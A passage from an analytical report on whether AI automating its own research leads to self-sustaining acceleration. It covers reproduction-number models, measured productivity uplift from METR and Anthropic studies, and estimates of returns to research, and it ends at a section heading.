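Burtsev notes that these dates are not forecasts. He chose the 24-year baseline to match a survey of experts whose median date for AGI was 2050, and he picked the half-year delay because it seemed plausible. Nobody has measured the recursive gain, the hardening or how fast closure rises, and he chose values that produce clearly different outcomes. The positions of AGI and ASI on the scale are also illustrative. The model can therefore show that a brief, barely visible crossing is possible, but not which row of the table describes the real world.

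The fixed limit at *x* = 1 is another simplification. Burtsev allows that a new architecture or theoretical insight could push the limit outwards, which would make research easier again and raise R_AI. AI progress might then go through several bursts of self-amplification, each ending when researchers have used up the new opportunities.

### How the delay limits the speed

The time between infections determines how quickly an epidemic with a given reproduction number grows, and Burtsev's delay has the same effect on a company's lead. A small lead can multiply by at most R_AI in each development cycle, however much money and effort the company adds. Its growth rate therefore approaches ln R_AI / τ, which is also the growth rate of an epidemic in which every infection takes the same time to cause the next.

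With a reproduction number of 1.06, the weak scenario's peak, and a half-year cycle, a lead would take at least six years to double. With a reproduction number of 2, it could double every six months. More researchers could bring growth closer to these speeds, but exceeding them would require a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number.

### How laboratories below 1 can together be above it

The model so far represents AI development as a single loop. In practice, companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so a gain at one company can raise productivity at another.

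Two laboratories whose gains would fade in isolation can sustain growth together. For example, they might each have a reproduction number of 0.8, with 30% of a gain at either one producing an additional gain at the other in the next cycle. A gain of 100 at the first laboratory would then lead to gains of 80 there and 30 at the second. One cycle later, the first would gain 73 (64 from its own earlier gain and 9 from the second laboratory's), and the second would gain 48. The total would grow from 100 to 110 to 121, giving the two laboratories a combined reproduction number of 1.1.

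Burtsev puts these figures in a matrix, with each laboratory's own reproduction number on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories elsewhere. The combined number is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the total grows each cycle once each laboratory's share of it is steady. He proves, for the case without delays, that the group amplifies gains when this factor is above 1, even if every laboratory's own number is below 1.

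Epidemiologists use the same mathematics. *Structure of epidemic models* defines each entry in their matrix as the number of cases in one group that a typical infected person in another group causes. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, explains geometrically why the matrix's overall growth factor decides whether an epidemic takes off. A disease that would die out in either of two isolated towns might persist if people travel between them. The mathematical analogy is exact, at least while the gains in AI or the outbreaks are small.

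Burtsev compares three illustrative arrangements. Three secretive laboratories with strong internal loops, the best of them exactly at 1, reach AGI after 10.4 years and ASI 6.1 years later. Three open laboratories, all below 1 but with strong exchange between them, put in 20% less effort and have a slower cycle, but they reach AGI after 9.8 years and ASI 2.8 years later. Rival blocs that put in 20% more effort than the reference level but share less reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, and ASI 4.4 years later.

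The result means that a company could correctly measure its own loop as below 1 while the industry's was above 1. But the result depends on each gain being new to the laboratory that receives it. If two companies have already made the same discovery independently, publishing it helps neither, and AI companies tend to work on similar ideas. Nobody knows how much they gain from one another's discoveries.

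The same principle can apply to fields of research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network in which progress in one field, such as software, raises productivity in others. They show that growth can accelerate if the feedback loops between fields and through the wider economy are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

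### Where the two reproduction numbers differ

An epidemic's reproduction number and Burtsev's both have a threshold at 1, but crossing it has different consequences. The table applies when the number stays constant and, for AI, when outside inputs do too.

| Reproduction number | Epidemic | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | New cases fall towards zero | Capability keeps rising, at a falling percentage rate |
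| Exactly 1 | New cases stay level | Capability grows exponentially |
| Above 1 | New cases grow exponentially | Capability grows faster than exponentially |

The difference comes from what each number measures. An epidemic's reproduction number compares one generation of cases with the next. Burtsev's number measures how a gain affects the speed of later progress, so when it is above 1, each gain raises the growth rate. A virus would behave this way only if it became more contagious with every generation.

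When *r* is below 1, AI research doesn't die out as an epidemic does, because people and chips keep producing improvements and earlier improvements remain in use. If outside inputs keep growing, even weak feedback can produce fast, steady growth. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and AI does all the research, running on a stock of chips that grows by 10% a year. Efficiency eventually grows by 40% a year. Research effort then grows by 50% a year, 10 points from the chips and 40 from the efficiency gains, and 0.8 times that 50% gives the 40% growth in efficiency. If efficiency gains didn't feed back into research, effort would grow by only 10% a year and efficiency by 8%.

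Feedback has multiplied the growth rate by five. Similarly, in an epidemic with a reproduction number of 0.8, each imported case leads to five cases, including itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...). Most of the activity in both examples comes from feedback, but it depends on a supply from outside. If the stock of chips stopped growing, efficiency growth would start to fall from 40%.

"Self-reinforcing like a virus" is therefore a weaker claim than "self-sustaining acceleration". Shumer's statement that each model helps build the next is true at any reproduction number above zero, and at 0.8 that help could account for most of the growth. A reproduction number of 1 would be enough for AI efficiency to grow exponentially with researchers and chips held fixed, as infections do early in an epidemic. Good's explosion requires the number to stay above 1 through many rounds of improvement while the remaining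 ideas get harder to find.

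## How much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers

Every model of self-sustaining acceleration needs a figure for how much AI helps with research, and Burtsev had to choose his because nobody had measured it. The closest thing people have tried to measure is uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's or engineer's output. Published estimates run from about 0.8, which is a slowdown, to 12. Much of this range arises because people measured different things. Some timed tasks, some asked workers for their impressions, some counted lines of code, and some gave AI systems research problems to solve.

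### Timing developers with and without AI

The strictest test, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, gave the lowest figure. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, because developers left to themselves would use it mostly where it helps. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to a later update by METR (2026). That is an uplift of 0.84. Dubach points out that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

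The trial covered a narrow kind of work. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, a project that recreates most of a web browser in the programming language JavaScript. People who know such a project well may gain less from AI than people starting something new. The selection of tasks was also slightly biased. Another participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, admitted keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The same developer thought citing the result even three months later would be a mistake, because the models were improving so quickly.

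METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These are uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

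A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI would then save 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the measured saving would be 5%.

The second trial had other problems. Some developers left tasks unfinished that they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others did something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding these developers up, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. Both trials covered work on open-source software, so even a precise result would not have applied directly to the development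 of new AI models.

Researchers can estimate the speedup from records of past work, without taking AI away from anyone. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) examined how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that they finished tasks with the agent 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without it. The sample is tiny and includes only tasks for which people chose to use the agent. METR therefore treats the figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain, and expects the true gain to be much lower.

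### Asking the people who do the work

Companies can cheaply and easily survey their own researchers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken far longer by hand. This is a large gain in speed, but a small gain in value if the project hardly needed the display.

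The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of the respondent a team would have to hire if none of them could use AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR considers value the better guide to how much a person contributes to AI research, though people find it harder to judge.

Even these lower figures are probably too high. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Respondents to the new survey put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3, but METR's trial, which was running that month with different people, measured a slowdown. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing about the earlier trial and correcting for it. They may also have corrected too much.

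METR also examined seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical of technical workers. The respondents seem to believe their answers, since the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. But the developers in the 2025 trial also believed AI was helping them.

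Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself. The question covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude displays that nobody needed. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have considered the question carefully.

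METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long everything they now do with AI would have taken by hand. This would inflate their estimates of the speedup, because they would not have done many of those tasks without AI. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and how finely it divided the questions. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. The poll of 130 was a clear improvement in size, but a larger sample does not correct a bias that most respondents share.

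Averages also need more caution than medians, because a few very high answers can raise them. In an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, the median uplift was 2 but the mean was above 3, according to a comment quoted by the forum user wunan. The highest figure anyone has reported is an average. By October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier.

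The figure comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw the polls during an investigation at the company and considered them very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

The investigation included about 15 interviews, and staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by doing research on its own, as Mowshowitz quotes from the report. But outsiders cannot check how METR weighed the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that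 "it’s hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Counting code

The amount of code engineers produce is easier to measure than its value. The number of lines that each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

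Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. A model may write 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100. When code takes less effort to produce, people also take on jobs they would otherwise have left alone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would not have spent that long on them.

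The amount of code being written has also grown rapidly outside AI companies. GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on course for about 14 billion a year. This increase is unlikely to mean that the world's programmers became 14 times as productive.

Claude's share of the code is an even weaker measure of speedup. An engineer who dictated every function to Claude and corrected it line by line could truthfully report that Claude had written all the code, yet finish no sooner than before. Anthropic has some evidence that this is not typical. On its most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

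In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic reported that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. The 45-fold figure may continue the earlier series, which also measured output per engineer against 2024. If so, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter.

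These figures are hard to reconcile, though. If Claude wrote at least 80% of the code in the second quarter, the remaining code per engineer was at most 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024. If Claude's share in the third quarter was only just over 90%, the remaining code was about 4.5 times the 2024 level. The code that Claude did not write would then have nearly tripled in three months, while people were handing more of their work to Claude. Claude's share in the third quarter would have to be above 96% for the remaining code not to have grown.

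The filing may also count more kinds of code. Anthropic's essay had put Claude's share at over 80% of the code merged for use in the company's products and systems, and noted that the company's leaders estimated 90% or more if scripts and experimental code were included. A broader count could explain part of the jump from 8 to 45, so the two multiples don't reliably show a fivefold rise in output.

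Companies can also measure the resources their agents use. OpenAI has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing power that goes to internal coding agents, so that share must have started at 1% or less. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links a change in the pace of progress with AI's growing contribution to its own development. The figures from both companies show that they rely heavily on agents, but they measure the resources used in research rather than its results.

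### Setting AI research problems

A test with a measurable result avoids the difficulties of counting lines of code. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

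The comparison over time is informative because the task stayed the same. The number 52 is much less informative, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Companies have already optimised their main training code heavily, and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training.

Optimising code has a clear goal, but much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to do next. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's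 64% of the time.

The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred Claude's suggestion in only about 20% of them. If real research consisted only of these two kinds of moments, and researchers chose poorly in one out of ten, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. It would be better half the time only if about two-thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could recognise when its suggestion was better.

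Judging whole projects seems harder still for AI. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and tries to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs in the test, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would have worked.

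Agents have done much better when people choose the problem. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. On the project's scale, 0% was the weak model's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and reached 23%. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings with one another and reached 97%.

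However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 worth of computing power, while two people working ordinary hours for a week would put in about 80 hours. This may not matter to an AI company, which can run agents in parallel and overnight. A more serious weakness is that the agents' method, though it worked very well on the problem as people had set it up, did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

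### Choosing experiments against human experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested more systematically how well models choose experiments. They devised eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test describes an experiment in words and later interprets the result. A separate agent, which always uses Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model can't raise its score by being a better programmer.

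Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, within a limit of five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts worked on each problem, under the same limits and with the same coding agent. They could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard for the models.

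The main result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

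The quality of the models' final results grew much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results, it doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress on a research problem usually slows as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert has a score of 0.9 after 20 hours of computing time and finishes with 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 1.1.

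The multiplier is the better measure for a company that wants to reach a known level of performance cheaply, while the final score matters more for one that wants results nobody has achieved before. The rapid doubling since December 2025 is therefore good evidence that AI is getting more efficient at experiments, but weaker evidence that its discoveries are improving at the same pace.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the solutions for novelty. Most followed standard recipes or combined known methods, a few changed a known method, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% followed standard recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one, so these results don't show that AI is less original than human researchers. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for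 anyone to invent much, or new methods may not improve results on these problems.

The experts did handle chance better. In the strongest attempts, experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. Predicting results saves computing power because researchers can skip experiments whose outcomes they already know.

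The problems were tidier than most research because each came with a quick and reliable way to score attempts, which researchers at AI companies often have to construct themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score available, and with only four problems the fall was not statistically significant. Still, a drop of about half is large enough to doubt that results on tidy problems carry over to messier ones.

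The multiplier of 2.3 compares an AI with a person who has no AI, on problems that somebody else chose, so it isn't an uplift either. To find the uplift, researchers would have to compare people who can consult Opus 5.5 with people who can't. The uplift could be higher or lower than 2.3, because an expert might catch the model's mistakes about chance results or might overrule its good ideas.

### How much of the research Claude leads

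In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly measuring how often companies let AI take charge of real problems, which tests with set problems don't show. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, at which AI works without any human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

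Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work had reached level 5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models.

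The estimate is based on Anthropic's own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI, and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models overrate Claude's contribution, the estimate will be too high. The trend from February to August might still be accurate if the bias stayed the same throughout.

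The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the rise makes it look. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 once AI can do most of it. If Claude went from handling slightly less than half of many tasks to slightly more than half, the share of tasks it leads could rise from almost nothing to a quarter with only a small gain in ability.

A more basic problem is that the share of work Claude leads does not measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude took as long over its 26% as people would have, research would go no faster, although those people would be free to do something else. If Claude did its 26% instantly and did not affect the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other 74%.

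### From one task to the whole job

AI can speed up single tasks a lot but a whole project only modestly, because the parts it doesn't speed up take as long as before. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 60 hours of that work tenfold. Those 60 hours shrink to 6, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 hours and is about 2.2 times as fast.

In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

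1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole for several combinations.

| Share of the work affected | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |

Once AI does part of the work ten times faster, speeding up that part further adds little. Extending AI to a larger share of the work helps far more. A rise from 3 to 52 in Anthropic's code-speed test may therefore matter less to the company's progress than a model that can take over a task earlier models could not do at all.

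Researchers can honestly report very different uplifts depending on whether they consider their old workload or their present one. For example, a researcher might spend 24 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and 16 on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 18.4 hours, an uplift of 2.2. But the researcher may then do much more coding and still spend 24 hours a week on it. That much coding would take 240 hours by hand, so the present week's work would take 256 hours without AI, which is 6.4 times as long. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys make this second kind of comparison. The larger figure measures progress only if the extra code is as valuable as the code the researcher wrote before.

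A very high uplift also requires AI to speed up almost all of a person's work. For a researcher to do the same job 12 times as fast, the tasks AI doesn't speed up can take at most a twelfth of the original time. So AI would have to speed up at least 92% of the job, including meetings, reading, deciding what to try and waiting for results. For an uplift of 4, the minimum is 75%.

Speeding up one task can also create a bottleneck in the next. At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so review has begun to hold up the work. The company now has Claude check every proposed change first, which reduces the work for human reviewers but doesn't eliminate it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

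The law applies to a company as well as to a person. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, while the staff believed that they were about 12 times as productive. Both could be right if the staff's own work used to take about 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and the rest was spent waiting for experiments and training runs that take as long as ever. Doing the staff's part 12 times as fast would then double the overall speed. Even if the staff became 100 times as productive, progress would be only about 2.2 times as fast as it was without AI.

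## Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at one company, progress may not keep accelerating with the same staff and chips. That depends on how much research each improvement in AI adds, and on how much further improvement the extra research brings. Economists can estimate the second factor, the returns to research (*r*), from fields where people do all the work. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate whenever *r* was above 1.

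### Estimates of the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper reported that research had also become less productive in farming, medicine and most of the companies studied. Bloom and colleagues calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

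*r* can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the research effort behind it grew by about 7%, so *r* was about 5. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research effort by about 5%, so *r* was about 0.3. Both needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace, but the chip industry got far more from each increase in effort.

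Dividing one growth rate by the other works only if both have been steady for a long time. If a field's research effort did not grow, the field would still make some progress, and the division would give an infinite *r*. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) instead fitted Jones's equation to the data, allowing for random ups and downs. One of their cases was the chess program Stockfish, whose efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%. Simple division gives an *r* of 2.4, but the fitted value was 0.83, so the simple method was wrong by a factor of nearly three and put *r* above 1 instead of below it.

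Erdil and colleagues also reexamined Bloom's data on the American economy and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. The two series had risen together so closely that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for distinguishing the two exponents in Jones's equation. This weakens the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't show that they are getting easier to find.

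For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over periods of 4 to 20-odd years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, and combined the two figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions. The table gives their results and a later estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Tadepalli cites.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
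|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges are entirely above it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25 as its default. The figure for language models is the most relevant, but like the others it comes from a period when researchers had more computing power each year, whereas self-sustaining acceleration has to happen with a fixed amount.

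Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to allow for this. They started from the estimate for computer vision and argued that it was too low for AI software as a whole, because it left out improvements made after the main training run, which might double *r*, and entirely new abilities, which might double it again. Their best guess was between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because with fixed hardware researchers could run fewer experiments and could not look for easy gains at each new scale.

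These adjustments depend on judgement, and so does much of the evidence behind them. For example, Eth and Davidson put *r* for algorithms in general at about 4 by dividing 28% growth in efficiency by 7% growth in the number of programmers, the same method that failed for chess. They warned readers to treat that figure with great caution. They also pointed out that AI could progress quickly for a while even with *r* below 1. If AI took over all the research when software was doubling every month, an *r* of 0.7 would still produce a 30-fold improvement in the first year.

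The best estimates put *r* near 1, and nobody can say with confidence whether it is above or below. If AI did all the research, whether the feedback is strong enough would depend almost entirely on whether *r* is above 1. At present AI does only part of the research, so a gain in efficiency adds less to research effort than *r* alone would imply.

### A condition with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by splitting the loop into three steps. If they divide the indirect effect of AI on research by the rate at which ideas get harder to find, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

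return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

They estimate the first term, *r*, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, which should be roughly right as long as progress has been steady. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They weight each input by its share of spending, because a company that spends well should spend most on whatever adds most to its research.

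The second term is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. In the simple model in which AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so these two terms multiply to exactly 1 and only *r* is left. If we ignore the delay, the product of all three terms equals Burtsev's recursive reproduction number.

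Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as *e* raised to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a one-point gain is the same proportional gain in capability anywhere on the scale. This choice affects the size of the second and third terms but not their product, because it divides one by the same factor it multiplies the other by.

### Working the calibration through

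Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1. Algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, according to a 2024 estimate, and the staff of AI companies and the computing power available for experiments had been growing at roughly the same rate. The computing power used to run coding agents has recently grown much faster, but they assumed it was still a small part of spending.

For the third term, they compared models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. The slope was about 6.5, so doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points.

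With these values, the product reaches 1 if the second term is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point then has to raise research effort by about 15% (in natural logarithms, or nearer 17% with ordinary compounding). Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if moving from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the product is

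1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56.

Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency and so gains 4.5 ECI points. At 9% a point, its research effort rises by about 48%. Effort would have to rise by 100% for the next doubling to come as quickly as the last, so progress would slow without more staff or chips. For the product to reach 1 over those 16 points, the uplift would have had to be e^(16/6.5), or nearly twelvefold.

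A product of 0.56 still means a lot of feedback. If it stayed at that level while staff and computing power kept growing steadily, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback, since 1 / (1 − 0.56) is about 2.3.

### How far the answer depends on its inputs

Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The paper does not work out what happens under other assumptions, but its condition makes this easy to do. The table shows the result of changing one or two inputs at a time. All the products except the one in the first row were calculated for this report.

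| Assumption | Return to research | Extra research effort per ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 1.0 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift | 1.0 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift, but staff are a third of research effort | 1.0 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | 9% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.2 |
| 10-fold a year and twofold uplift | 2.1 | 4% | 0.59 |
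| 10-fold a year and staff are a third of research effort | 2.1 | 3% | 0.39 |

The only row above 1 combines the highest published estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, with the fourfold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate, which covers all the methods that go into a finished model, whereas the threefold estimate covers only the first stage of training. But another estimate of the whole process is 3.5-fold a year. Part of the tenfold gain may also come from better training data, which companies pay for but this calculation doesn't count as research effort. If so, the return to research is below 2.1.

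The fourfold uplift is even more doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and the median answers about value in METR's survey were twofold or less. The uplift and the score also come from different models, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview were, for example, 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the product would be 0.45.

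A larger problem is that making staff four times as productive does not multiply research effort by four, since research also needs experiments. One study found that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which gives the 0.19 in the table.

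Estimates of how much staff uplift speeds up overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift of around 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was very sceptical of that and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would be enough. On either estimate, a fourfold uplift would not double the pace, let alone quadruple it.

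These corrections mostly lower the product, so it was probably well below 1 in the first half of 2026. The main reason to doubt this is that the calculation averages over more than a year.

### Why the middle term is probably rising

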